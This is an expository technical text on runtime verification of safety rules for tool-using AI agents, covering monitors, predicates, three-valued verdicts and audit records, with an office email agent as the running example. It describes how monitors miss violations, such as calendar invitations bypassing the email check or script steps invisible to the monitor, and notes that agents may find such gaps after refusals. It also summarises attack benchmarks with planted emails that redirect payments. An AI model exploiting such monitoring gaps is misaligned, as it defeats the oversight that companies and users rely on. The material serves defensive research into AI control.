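# Runtime verification of safety constraints in AI systems: predicates, missing evidence and audit records

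## What runtime verification is, and the example used throughout

Runtime verification checks a computer system while it runs. A program reads the events that the system emits, compares them with a condition that someone wrote in advance, and reports whether the run met that condition. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018), following earlier literature, defines the method as checking whether "a run of a system" satisfies or violates a given property, so the result applies only to the run that happened. Engineers have long used runtime verification on conventional software, and researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are language models that call tools (functions that search a database, read a mailbox or send money) and choose the next call themselves.

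### How it differs from proof and from testing

Model checking, a widely used automatic form of proof, works on a formal model of the system before anything runs. It goes through every behaviour the model allows and, if one breaks the property, returns it as a counterexample. Runtime verification covers only the executions that occur, so *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) rates its guarantees as weaker. In exchange, it gives very precise information about what the monitored system did, according to the working-group report *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019). For an agent that sends email, model checking could determine whether the agent could ever send a message without approval, while a runtime check could determine whether it did so on a particular afternoon.

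Testing also examines actual runs, but a tester constructs inputs and applies them to the system. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) points out that runtime verification does neither. The checking program in runtime verification does much the same job as a test oracle, the part of a test that decides whether the observed behaviour was right. Engineers also use runtime verification before release, for debugging and as part of testing. After release, customers, colleagues and attackers supply the situations, and some will be ones that no tester thought of.

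Proof over all possible runs is mostly infeasible for language models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, says that verifying a whole pipeline in advance is currently impractical if it contains a large language model, and recommends runtime verification as a complement. Bollig's lecture notes in *Runtime Verification* (2026) add that the method still works when no reliable model of the system exists and an observer can only watch what the system does.

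Proof can still complement runtime verification. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine for agents in which a user can ask whether a written policy could let the system reach a specified bad state from a given starting state, over traces of any length. A language model either attempts a proof, which the proof assistant Lean checks, or searches for a counterexample. The proof covers the policy, which is a small formal object, but not the agent's language model, so the engine still has to apply the policy to each call as the agent works.

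### From events to a verdict

A *constraint* is a stated condition that the system's behaviour must satisfy. The *trace* is the sequence of events that a run produces. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), the trace consists of user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, but not the model's internal reasoning. A *predicate* is a function that checks a condition against recorded facts about a run and returns true or false. The *monitor* is the program that reads the trace and gives a *verdict* on each constraint.

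Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, give this a compact mathematical form. Let I be the set of possible inputs to the AI system and O the set of its possible outputs. A property to assess is then a function

f : (I × O)⁺ → V

from non-empty finite sequences of input-output pairs to a set of values V, and a monitor is a program that computes f. The argument of f is the whole history so far, so the same final step can receive different verdicts after different histories. The definition also leaves V open. For safety constraints three values are useful: *violated*, *cleared* (the monitor completed the check on sufficient evidence and found no breach) and *undetermined*. Temporal logics have three-valued verdicts of their own, for runs that have not finished.

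Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor. Some of the runs came from STAC, a benchmark of 483 attacks in which harm builds up over a chain of harmless-looking calls. In one chain, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool that confirms a deletion, and deletes. A conversion script drops the two read-only calls and leaves two events, an approval followed by a destructive action. The constraint requires an earlier approval for every such action. The approval comes before the deletion, so the predicate is satisfied and the monitor reports no violation. In another chain, the agent exports data with no approval anywhere in the log, and the monitor reports a violation.

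Both verdicts are only as reliable as the script that produced the events. An early version of the script treated "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, so it counted unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack as approvals. Kekatos and colleagues found and corrected the error, but a monitor cannot detect such errors by itself.

### An office agent under four rules

Suppose that a company runs an office agent that reads customer records and sends email. The company sets four rules.

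- R1: every email to an outside address has a recorded human approval before it is sent.
- R2: the agent sends at most 50 outside emails a day.
- R3: no email contains data from restricted records unless redacted.
- R4: no email misleads its recipient.

The company's rules need a check outside the agent, because putting them in the agent's instructions does not enforce them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes this problem in customer-service settings, where the model is supposed to follow a policy written in prose, but the tool executes any call with well-formed arguments. A forbidden action therefore succeeds without an error. The office agent's email tool would behave the same way, since it requires only a valid address and a message body. Some of the rules can be checked much more fully than others.

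R1 is the easiest rule to check. For each email, the predicate checks whether the address is outside the company and whether the trace contains an earlier approval of that email. Ordinary events supply both facts, provided approvals go through a system that logs them. Alamdari and colleagues give a rule with the same structure from finance, under which no transaction above $10,000 goes through without human authorisation. The approval event has to identify the exact message it approves, because an approval of another email or of an earlier draft should not count.

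R2 requires a count and a clock. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a comparable limit for physical devices, which triggers on the third command to a device within six hours but not when the same commands are further apart. A log that records only the order of events could not support either rule, and for R2 it would not show where one day ends.

A rule that a program could check may still go unchecked. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of how software specifies its requirements when it calls a language model, found that 67% of the constraints in prompts were only requests, with no later check that the model had complied. Code could have checked 268 of these constraints, such as limits on the length of a list. R2 could easily go unchecked in the same way.

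R3 can't be checked from the text of the email alone. A sentence saying that a customer closed an account in March might come from a restricted file, or from a letter that the customer sent to everybody. Kekatos and colleagues give a banking example with the same structure. Two runs contain the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, and send money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to an account number that the lookup returned, while in the other it goes to a number that appears only in the text of a planted email. The last call looks ordinary in both runs, so only the earlier part of the trace distinguishes them.

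To check R3, the monitor must be able to determine which record each piece of data came from, whether that record was restricted, and whether redaction took place. If the agent's software labels data with its origin and keeps the label when the data enters the draft, the predicate is little more than a lookup. Without labels, the monitor could search the draft for copied text, but this would miss paraphrases, which language models often produce.

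R4 has no mechanical predicate, because whether an email misleads depends on what its words mean, what is true, and what this recipient will take from it. Kekatos and colleagues call policies that judge the meaning of free text "content-semantic" and say that monitoring a trace's structure cannot check them. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe, their general-purpose rules flagged only 71 of 301 unsafe records, along with 44 of 270 safe ones. They attribute the low figure to the fact that most of the unsafe cases are unsafe because of what the text says, such as a privacy leak or bad advice.

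One option is to ask another language model. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a question close to R4, whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Its policy engine gives both texts to a second model and asks for a yes or a no. The answer can stop some bad emails, but it is only evidence about R4, because the model can be wrong and because a faithful summary of an outdated document still misleads. Tiffany and colleagues don't rely on these checks when they estimate how well their policies hold up in the worst case. They assume that every such check passes.

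### A missing predicate and missing evidence

In a run without origin labels, R3 and R4 are both *unassessable*, meaning that the monitor has no basis for a verdict of violated or cleared. R3 is *runtime-checkable* because it has a predicate, but this run lacks the evidence that predicate needs. R4 would be unassessable even with the labels because it is *non-checkable*, meaning that no available predicate over observable events settles it.

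R3 can therefore be made assessable. Kekatos and colleagues examined 6,899 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, and found no approvals or timestamps in any of them. Without timestamps, R2 could not be assessed on those runs either, even though it only requires counting to 50. They then looked at τ-bench, a benchmark whose policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes anything. There, 1,039 of 1,980 runs contain explicit permission before the change. They conclude that the shortage of approvals is "a fixable instrumentation gap and not an intrinsic limit". The fix may require more than an extra column in the log, because AgentDojo gives the user only a single message at the start of each run, which leaves no point at which anyone could approve an action. Adding a column would not make R4 assessable.

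The AgentDojo runs also show how easily missing evidence can be mistaken for a violation. Rules like R1 require an earlier approval, so they flag every risky action when the trace cannot contain approvals. They fired in 36 of 123 harmless runs by the model GPT-4o. For the office agent, an email with no logged approval violates R1 if approvals reliably reach the log, but R1 is undetermined if the approval system has been offline since noon.

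### Verdict and response

A verdict states what the evidence supports about a constraint. A *response* is what the system does next, which may be to allow the email, block it, hold it or ask a person. A monitor in the strict sense only delivers verdicts and does not change the run. The detection monitors in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) can finish with "yes", "no" or an inconclusive "end", and none of these is an instruction. Alamdari and colleagues also use a separate term, "intervening monitor", for a program that changes the agent's inputs or outputs.

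Deployed systems often put judging and acting into one component, which makes the distinction easy to miss. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor suspends each tool call, works out the state that the call would lead to, and applies the policy to that state. After this judgment, it either lets the call proceed or blocks it and sends the agent feedback. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for governing agents at run time, gives each constraint one field for the predicate and another for the response, which can be block, log, escalate or abort. An operator can therefore change what happens after a failed check without changing the check itself.

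Companies can respond differently to the same verdict. Suppose the approval system is offline when the office agent is about to email a supplier to confirm a delivery date. R1 is undetermined. A cautious company holds the email until the system comes back, while a less cautious one sends it because delivery dates are harmless. Neither response adds anything to what is known about the approval. R4 is undetermined for every email the agent writes, so a company that blocked emails on that verdict would block all of them. It will instead let them out and perhaps have someone read a sample. The response can also be milder than the verdict suggests. For example, the fifty-first email of the day violates R2, but the company may decide only to log it.

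If the log keeps only the response, someone writing a report may record "allowed" as "passed", and nobody can later tell which emails the monitor cleared and which went out because no check was possible. They may also record "blocked" as "violated" and so count breaches that may never have occurred.

So the verdict needs an entry of its own, but it is not obvious what to record for R3 when the origin data is missing, or for R4 at any time. Suppose the agent sends 38 outside emails in a day. Every approval is in the log and the count is under 50, so R1 and R2 are satisfied. The monitor never received the origin labels for six of the emails. Nothing in the trace shows a breach of R3 in those six, or of R4 in any of the 38. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* that a monitor can conclude nothing about compliance from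 a trace without a violation while relevant events may still be missing. Recording "not violated" wherever nothing shows a violation could therefore be misleading.

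## How a safety constraint is written as a check and placed in the agent's loop

R1, the approval rule for outside emails, starts as a sentence in a company policy. To turn it into a running check, an engineer has to name the event that triggers the check, write the predicate, decide where in the agent's loop to evaluate it, and choose the response.

### Making the sentence precise

The programmer has to define "outside address" precisely, because the company may own several domains and a mailing list at an internal address may forward to customers. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, work through similar ambiguities for an agent that looks for security holes in a client's web servers. The client permits tests on all subdomains of its own domain, but a subdomain can point to another firm's server, and a permitted page can redirect the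 agent to a forbidden site. They judge each request by its own target, so the agent may make the request that returns the redirect but not the one that follows it to the forbidden site. The client also sets a limit of 10,000 requests, and David and colleagues count the requests that took place rather than use the agent's own tally. R2 needs a similar decision, because one message to 60 customers could count as one email or as 60.

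He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write policy sentences as logical formulas over an agent's tool calls. One airline rule tells the agent to check whether any flight has been flown before it cancels a reservation. Their formula is, in slightly simplified notation:

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

Every cancellation c must have an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation for flown flights and confirmed there were none. The original sentence mentions only the check, so read literally, it would permit an agent to check, learn that the passenger had already flown, and cancel anyway. A language model drafts the formulas. People correct them and go through the policy clause by clause to confirm that every rule about changing stored data has at least one formula, if tool calls can show whether the agent followed that rule.

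### A rule as trigger, predicates and response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a small language for rules of this kind. They define a rule r as a triple

r = (η, P, E)

where η is the triggering event, P is a set of predicates, and E is a sequence of enforcement functions, which carry out the response. The trigger can be a change of state, an action that the agent is about to take, or the end of the task. When it occurs, a program evaluates the predicates. If all of them return true, the rule counts as violated and the enforcement functions run. They can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider.

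R1 would look like this:

```
rule @approve_outside_email
trigger send_email
check
  is_outside_address
  !has_approval_for_this_message
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The predicates describe a breach, in which the address is outside the company and nobody has approved this message. An engineer still has to write both predicates as ordinary code. If the user approves the email at the inspection step, the system also has to log that approval, or the email will go out without the record that R1 requires.

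These predicates return only true or false, so they can't return "undetermined" when evidence is missing. If the list of company domains is unavailable and `is_outside_address` returns false by default, the rule doesn't fire and the email is sent without approval. If the approval log is unavailable instead, the search finds no approval, so the rule fires and the user is asked to approve the email.

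Wang and colleagues attached their language to LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, by intercepting the function that runs each step of the agent's loop. In one of three tests, they gave an agent that writes and runs code 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec dataset, 30 in each of 25 categories, and wrote one rule per category by hand. The agent planned to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% matches these counts only if two categories are excluded. Inspection showed that the code in those categories did not contain the fault the instruction had asked for. Wang and colleagues then examined the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run.

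In the second setting, a simulated household robot received dangerous instructions in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules it carried out up to 79% of them, depending on the category, and with rules it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the third setting, a self-driving system with rules obeyed traffic laws in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken them. Evaluating the predicates took under 3 milliseconds on average, while a coding task took about 25 seconds. But Wang and colleagues wrote the coding rules from descriptions of the same risks that the dataset tests. The results therefore show that people can express many known risks as rules, but much less about risks nobody has described.

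### Rules that depend on earlier steps

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for rules that, like R1, tie an action to an earlier event. The monitor converts each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and an output, and keeps the events in order. It then passes the rule to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

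For R1, the monitor would generate one condition for each event e:

outside_send(e) ⇒ ⋁ₑ′≺ₑ ( approve(e′) ∧ e′[message] = e[message] )

If e sends a message to an outside address, then at least one earlier event e′ must approve that message. (The large ∨ means "or" over all earlier events.) The solver receives these conditions and the recorded facts. If the conditions contradict the facts, the run has broken the rule.

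Suppose a manager approves draft 1, and the agent rewrites it as draft 2 and then tries to send draft 2 to a customer. The condition on the sending event requires an earlier approval of draft 2, but the facts contain only an approval of draft 1, so the condition contradicts the facts. The solver can also return a minimal unsatisfiable core, which is a set of conditions that contradicts the facts but would no longer do so if any one condition were removed. Here the core contains only the condition on the sending event. Each condition belongs to one event, so the core identifies the call to block.

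The method assumes that the recorded facts are complete. If an approval is missing from the facts, the solver treats it as never having happened, even though the log may have lost it.

Li and colleagues tested the monitor on 152 recorded agent runs that they had labelled by hand. It caught 69 of 72 violations and raised 8 false alarms on 80 harmless runs. AgentSpec caught 34 of the 72, with 12 false alarms. Most of the violations depended on several steps, and Li and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves without making them track earlier events. The formal definition of an AgentSpec predicate allows it to take the whole run so far as input, so an engineer could probably have written better rules. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, the two systems performed almost equally well.

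The labelling also favoured any monitor that reads traces. Li and colleagues kept a run as a violation only if its trace showed which events broke the rule, and they discarded sampled harmless runs whose traces lacked the evidence to judge them. The 96% detection rate therefore describes runs whose traces mostly contained the evidence a monitor needed.

### Where the check runs

SARC, Besanson's design for governing agents that separates predicate from response, gives each constraint five fields: *source*, *class*, *predicate*, *verification point* and *response*. The source is the law, contract or policy the constraint comes from. The class is hard, soft or escalation. A hard constraint permits no violations, a soft one permits them with a stated penalty, and an escalation constraint passes the decision to a person. Besanson calls a constraint missing any of the five fields "a comment",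 so R4, the rule against misleading emails, does not count as a constraint until someone finds a predicate for it.

In one worked example, a company interprets Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, to mean that a person must decide on every purchase order of €50,000 or more. The predicate checks whether the proposed call creates a purchase order and whether the amount reaches the threshold. The program evaluates the predicate before the call. If both are true, it holds the order for up to 600 seconds and refuses it if nobody answers. People still have to interpret the law, and a lawyer could reject the company's interpretation even if the check worked perfectly.

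SARC has four enforcement points, which differ in the evidence available and in what the system can still prevent.

| Enforcement point | Evidence available | What the system can still stop | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Current state and proposed call | The call itself | Look for an approval of this message |
| During the action | Partial output, running cost | The rest of the call | Halt a bulk mailing at the daily limit |
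| After the action | Result and changed state | The next action | Compare actual recipients with approved ones |
| Escalation | What the other points pass to a person | A held action, if the person answers in time | Ask a manager to approve the email |

Hard constraints belong before the action, or during it if the output arrives in a stream. Besanson gives a short calculation to show why a penalty in the agent's objective can't replace them. Suppose that a risky action brings a gain G with probability 1 − ε and breaks the rule with probability ε, which costs a penalty M. The safe action brings nothing. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the risky action whenever

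(1 − ε)G − εM > 0, which is the same as ε < G / (G + M).

If a risky action gains 1 when it succeeds and incurs a penalty of 999 when it fails, it is worth taking whenever the chance of failure is below one in a thousand. Raising the penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero, whereas a check that refuses the action removes the option.

The engineer must also decide which piece of software contains the check. An instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it. Code in the agent's loop is stronger, but the agent may achieve the same effect another way, for example by running a script that sends mail. Besanson rates a check inside the tool as stronger still, because the agent cannot get around a tool that blocks the action. Controls outside the agent's process rank highest in Besanson's ordering.

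A check placed farther from the agent may also have less information. David and colleagues point out that a monitor in the operating system's kernel can detect which server an agent contacts, but cannot by itself read the type of web request inside an encrypted connection. Similarly, a check on the office network would detect a connection to the mail server but not the email's recipient or text, both of which are available in the email tool.

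### A simulated purchasing department

Besanson compared five arrangements in a simulated purchasing department. The simulation ran 50 times, each with a different random seed and 1,000 orders. Besanson set the agent's reward to the total amount it spent, to give it a reason to break the rules. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, and first-time suppliers needed a review. Once spending over 24 hours reached €475,000, the system was supposed to slow purchases.

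When the system checked orders only after execution, an average of 26.8 unapproved large orders went through per run. None went through under SARC with exact predicates, under a plain if-statement placed before the purchasing tool, or under a general policy engine. The benefit on large orders therefore came from checking before the action, which any of these arrangements can do. SARC did better than the policy engine on the spending limit, with 98.8 breaches per run compared with about 937. Besanson attributes this to the slow-down response in the SARC configuration and expects a policy engine with the same response to do about as well.

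Besanson then made the checks unreliable. When the predicates missed 10% of violations, 2.52 unapproved large orders per run went through. The figure was 1.20 when enforcement failed 5% of the time, and 3.66 with both faults. The remaining violations appear to grow with both the errors in the checks and the number of opportunities to break the rule, although Besanson concludes that they grow only with the errors. Ten per cent of 26.8 is about 2.7, close to the simulated result, so an agent that attempted twice as many unapproved orders would presumably get about twice as many through.

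The simulation's author set the error rates and the delays, so it is unsurprising that the results follow them closely. Besanson states that the experiment tests the architecture under controlled assumptions and does not estimate how a real purchasing agent would perform.

### Blocking an action and withholding its result

If a check finds that the office agent has already sent a restricted file to a customer, the system can hide the tool's confirmation from the agent, stop its next step, and alert someone, but the customer still has the file. A faster check would not help if it still ran after the email was sent. A check before the action prevents the breach, and as Li and colleagues note, a blocked call "has no effects to undo".

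A finding of "violated" also means something different in each check. Before the action, it means that the proposed call would break the rule if it went ahead. If the system blocks the call, the trace contains an attempt but no breach. After the action, the same finding means that the breach has happened.

Withholding a result can be enough when the harm lies in how the agent would use it. Looking up a customer record sends nothing outside the company, so a check can wait for the lookup to return and then remove the restricted fields before the language model reads them. For R3, which concerns restricted data in emails, this check is still preventive because it runs before the agent sends any email.

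He et al. check both before and after each tool call. Before the call, their monitor adds the proposed call to the trace and blocks it if any specification would fail. After the call, the monitor compares the result with what the tool's contract guarantees. If they don't match, it aborts the run because the earlier reasoning relied on those guarantees, but the call has already taken effect.

Sometimes a delay can turn a check after the action into one before it. If the email tool keeps each message in an outbox for ten minutes, a person has ten minutes to stop it. Besanson calls the time in which an action can still be undone without growing cost its *reversibility window*, and requires the system to refuse the action if no person can decide within it. Whether people can keep up depends on how many requests they receive. Besanson models them as a queue with utilisation

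ρ = λ / (cμ)

where λ is the rate at which requests arrive, c is the number of reviewers, and μ is the rate at which each one works. Two reviewers who need six minutes per request can handle 20 an hour. Under the standard formula for this kind of queue, requests wait about one minute on average when 8 arrive per hour, and about 26 minutes when 18 do. With a ten-minute limit, the busier office would refuse many emails simply because nobody had looked at them. If a reviewer edits an email before approving it, SARC also runs the earlier checks again on the edited version.

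Blocking a call can leave a task half finished. An agent may cancel a customer's old flight booking and then have the monitor block the new one, leaving the customer with neither. He et al. try to avoid this by having the agent write a plan and checking it with Dafny, an automated program verifier, before any tool runs. If the monitor later blocks a call, the plan shows the remaining permitted steps. On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four language models, every run met the specifications, compared with at most 93% for the alternatives. Task success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points above the best alternative. The perfect score means that the agent never broke the formulas the monitor enforced, but those formulas could still misstate the airline's policy.

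### What the predicate leaves out

The main objection to this approach is that a check enforces only what its predicate captures. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules, the rules stopped 87% of risky programs in cases the model had not seen. Some risky programs got through because a rule recognised only the sensitive files named in its examples. For the household robot, the model turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering a plant. In the driving tests, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, and one rule applied a bad-weather speed limit only in the fast lane.

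Li and colleagues found the same two kinds of error in their own system. A policy restricted bulk calendar changes, but the language model that translated it dropped the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged an ordinary change to one appointment. In another run, a script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the required integrity check. Both steps happened inside the script and never appeared as events, so the monitor missed the violation.

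David and colleagues prove that an agent behind their monitor stays within its contract even if an attacker controls its language model, and they checked the core of the proof in Lean. The guarantee holds only if every relevant effect passes through the monitor and the events describe those effects correctly. It does not cover errors in the contract or the meaning of the content inside a permitted action.

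In the office, an approved email that misleads a customer correctly passes R1, because R1 only requires approval. A calendar invitation to an outside guest with a full message in its description is more troublesome, because it never triggers `send_email` and so no check runs. The simulated purchasing department did not include gaps of this kind. Its predicates missed violations at random, whereas this gap lets every such invitation through. An agent that looks for another way to finish its task after each refusal may find the gap without intending to evade the rule.

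So the objection limits what a verdict can mean. "Cleared" for R1 means that the check found an approval for this message, but the email could still be harmful. Checks are still worth having, because a predicate is usually a short piece of code that people can read, test and correct, and each correction applies to every later run. The tests need harmless cases as well as violations, because a rule that banned all pouring would catch every dangerous pour but also block the safe ones.

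The company could close the calendar gap by applying R1 to every message that leaves its systems, whichever tool sends it. The mail server is the natural place for that check, but it would need access to the approval log and a reliable way to match each outgoing message to the draft the manager approved.

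## What a monitor can decide from a run that is unfinished or only partly seen

Suppose the mail server checks R1, the approval rule, on every outgoing message and has found an approval each time. The agent will keep working tomorrow, and its next email could go out without one, so the monitor can't yet conclude that the whole run satisfies R1. The monitor may also have missed events earlier in the run. In both cases, a definite verdict is justified only if it would be the same whatever the future or missed events turn out to be.

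### What a finite trace can prove

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. (A program that stops simply repeats its last state.) The same definitions work for sequences of events. A property P is a *safety property* if every violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can repair it:

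σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β : σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σ is an infinite trace, σᵢ is its first i events, and β is any infinite continuation. Such a σᵢ is usually called a *bad prefix*. R1 is a safety property. Once an unapproved email has gone to an outside address, the trace up to that point is a bad prefix, even if an approval is logged a minute later.

A *co-safety property* is the negation of a safety property. Every trace that satisfies it has a *good prefix*, a finite beginning after which no continuation can break the property. "The agent sends the March report to the auditor" is a co-safety rule. Once the agent emails the report, a monitor can conclude that the rule is met. Before then, no finite trace can establish a violation, because the agent may still send the report.

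"Every complaint is eventually answered" has no good or bad prefixes. If a complaint from Monday is still open on Friday, the agent may answer it on Saturday. If the agent has answered every complaint so far, it may still receive one that it never answers. The rule is a *liveness property*, which Alpern and Schneider define as a property that every finite trace can be extended to satisfy. (The March report rule also meets that definition, but it has good prefixes.) A company can make the rule checkable by adding a deadline. "Every complaint is answered within two working days" is a safety property, because any trace in which a complaint is still open after its deadline is a bad prefix.

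Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. One example is the rule that the agent sends no outside email until a manager enables it. Read strictly, this rule forbids early emails and requires the manager to enable outside email eventually. A monitor can catch an early email, but it can never establish that the manager will not enable outside email.

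### Three truth values

The usual language for rules of this kind is linear temporal logic, or LTL. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic: G φ means that φ always holds, F φ that it holds eventually, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does, and that ψ does occur. LTL formulas are true or false of infinite traces, which no monitor ever has. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2006), in *Monitoring of real-time properties*, therefore introduced a three-valued version for finite traces, now known as LTL3. If u is the trace so far, the value of a formula φ is

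- *true* if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ,
- *false* if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ,
- *inconclusive* otherwise.

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2007), a longer treatment by the same researchers, argues that using only two truth values would mislead. Its example has the same form as the rule about the manager's switch, ¬send U on. Before the manager uses the switch or the agent sends an email, "true" would hide the possibility that the agent will send one too early, and "false" would report a breach that has not happened. Under LTL3 the formula is inconclusive until one of these events occurs. It becomes true if the switch comes first and false if the email does, and the value cannot change afterwards.

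Because the definition depends on how the run could continue, a verdict can also come before the event that people would call the breach. Suppose an agent must send a customer a final statement, and must send nothing after the customer's account closes. If the account closes before the statement goes out, no continuation can satisfy both requirements. A monitor that follows LTL3 must then immediately report that the combined rule is false, even though the agent has sent no forbidden email.

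### An automaton for R1

To keep the automaton for R1 small, we assume that the agent works on one outside email at a time and that only three events matter: *approve*, *send* and *write*, which creates or changes the draft. Each approval covers only the current draft and allows the agent to send it once. Three states are then enough, and the run begins in state A.

| State | Output | Next state after *write* | after *approve* | after *send* |
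|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: current draft not approved | inconclusive | A | B | V |
| B: current draft approved | inconclusive | A | B | A |
| V: rule broken | false | V | V | V |

This is a Moore machine because its output depends only on its current state. The following trace repeats the earlier case of a draft rewritten after its approval and adds one late approval at the end.

| Event | State afterwards | Verdict on R1 |
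|---|---|---|
| 1. *write* (draft 1) | A | inconclusive |
| 2. *approve* (draft 1) | B | inconclusive |
| 3. *write* (draft 2) | A | inconclusive |
| 4. *send* (draft 2) | V | false |
| 5. *approve* (draft 2) | V | false |

No state outputs "true", because any run that has not yet broken R1 still could. From A, a single *send* breaks the rule, and from B, a *write* followed by a *send* does. If an agent never breaks R1, the monitor outputs "inconclusive" after every event and can report only that no violation has occurred so far.

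A program can build such a machine from any LTL formula. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) sets out the standard steps. The program translates the formula into an automaton that accepts the infinite traces satisfying it, then derives a finite automaton that accepts the finite traces that can still be extended to satisfy it. It does the same for the formula's negation, and the monitor runs both finite automata on the trace. The monitor outputs false if the trace can no longer satisfy the formula, true if it can no longer violate it, and inconclusive if both remain possible. For R1, the monitor never outputs true, because every finite trace can be extended to a violation.

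The monitor can reach "true" on a narrower rule, such as R1 applied only to the first sending of one particular draft. Once a manager has approved that draft, nothing later in the run can make its first sending unapproved, so the monitor can clear that sending. A second sending would need a new approval. The monitor can clear all 38 emails of a day in this way without ever clearing R1 for the agent's whole run. Similarly, it can never reach "true" on R2's limit of 50 emails a day for all future days, but it can for Tuesday alone at midnight if the agent has kept to the limit.

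Knowledge of the system can also let a monitor decide that a safety rule is true before the run ends. Bollig describes a system known to produce exactly one of two events, r or the error e, and nothing of interest afterwards. The safety rule "e never occurs" becomes true as soon as r appears, because the system can no longer produce e. Similarly, if R1 has not been broken, it becomes true when the company permanently deletes the office agent's mail account, provided the agent has no other way to send email.

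### "Presumably true"

People often want more than "inconclusive" from a monitor that has watched a system for a year. A four-valued version called RV-LTL splits that value into *presumably true* and *presumably false*. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) credits RV-LTL to Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. When LTL3 gives "inconclusive", RV-LTL chooses between the two values by evaluating the formula as if the run ended at the last event. Later events may change the result.

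Presumptive values add very little for a safety rule. Amjad and colleagues point out that the only one a safety rule can have is "presumably true", so for R1 it is another name for "inconclusive". The definition also doesn't include any estimate of how likely the agent is to obey the rule in future, although the word "presumably" suggests a probability.

The two values do differ for the complaints rule, which is presumably false while a complaint is open and presumably true when none is. Amjad and colleagues object that such answers can be arbitrary. Their example is a light that alternates between on and off, with the rule that it is on infinitely often. The verdict depends on whether the light is on or off when the observer stops watching. Similarly, if a busy complaints desk answers every complaint within the hour but always has at least one open, the rule is "presumably false" all day.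 That verdict correctly indicates that a complaint is open, which a manager may want to know, but it is poor evidence about whether the desk answers its complaints.

### Rules that never get a verdict

Some formulas are inconclusive after every finite trace, whatever happens. The complaints rule is one:

G (complaint → F answer)

Any finite trace u can be continued into an infinite trace that breaks the rule, if only complaints follow, or one that satisfies it, if only answers follow. (In this formula, one answer counts for every complaint open at the time.) A monitor that has seen only u therefore cannot decide whether the rule holds. Amjad and colleagues conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for this property.

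Pnueli and Zaks proposed a test for such cases in *PSL Model Checking and Run-Time Verification via Testers* (2006). As Bauer and colleagues restate it, a property is *monitorable* after a given trace if a monitor could still report that the property is violated or satisfied. They call a trace after which neither report is possible an *ugly prefix*, and a property monitorable as a whole if it has no ugly prefixes. Another common but weaker definition requires only that at least one finite trace be enough to show whether the property is satisfied or violated.

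The two definitions differ on a rule such as "either the first event puts the agent in test mode, or every complaint is eventually answered". If the first event puts the agent in test mode, the rule is satisfied at once. After any other first event, only the part about complaints remains, and no later event can produce a verdict, so the operator could turn the monitor off without losing one. The rule therefore meets the weaker definition but not the stricter one.

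All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable in the stricter sense, and so are some properties that are neither. But the definition requires only that some verdict always remain possible, and it may be the same verdict each time. R1, for example, is monitorable because a violation is always possible. Monitorability therefore does not guarantee that a well-behaved agent will eventually be cleared.

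### When the monitor has missed something

The discussion so far has assumed that the monitor sees every event up to the present. If it misses some, several different pasts may fit what it received. Bollig's notes state the condition for a verdict in terms of knowledge. The monitor may answer "true" only if the property holds on all executions compatible with the observations, and "false" only if it fails on all of them. For an unfinished run, these executions are all the possible continuations of every compatible past.

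One hidden event is enough to leave R1 undetermined. Suppose that the log numbers its entries, and the monitor receives entry 1, *write*, and entry 3, *send*. Entry 2 is missing. Three traces fit:

- *write, approve, send*, which complies with R1,
- *write, write, send*, which breaks it,
- *write, send, send*, which breaks it at the missing event.

Two of the three traces break R1 and one satisfies it, so R1 is undetermined for the email in entry 3. That count doesn't give the probability of a violation, because in this office the missing entry may nearly always be an approval.

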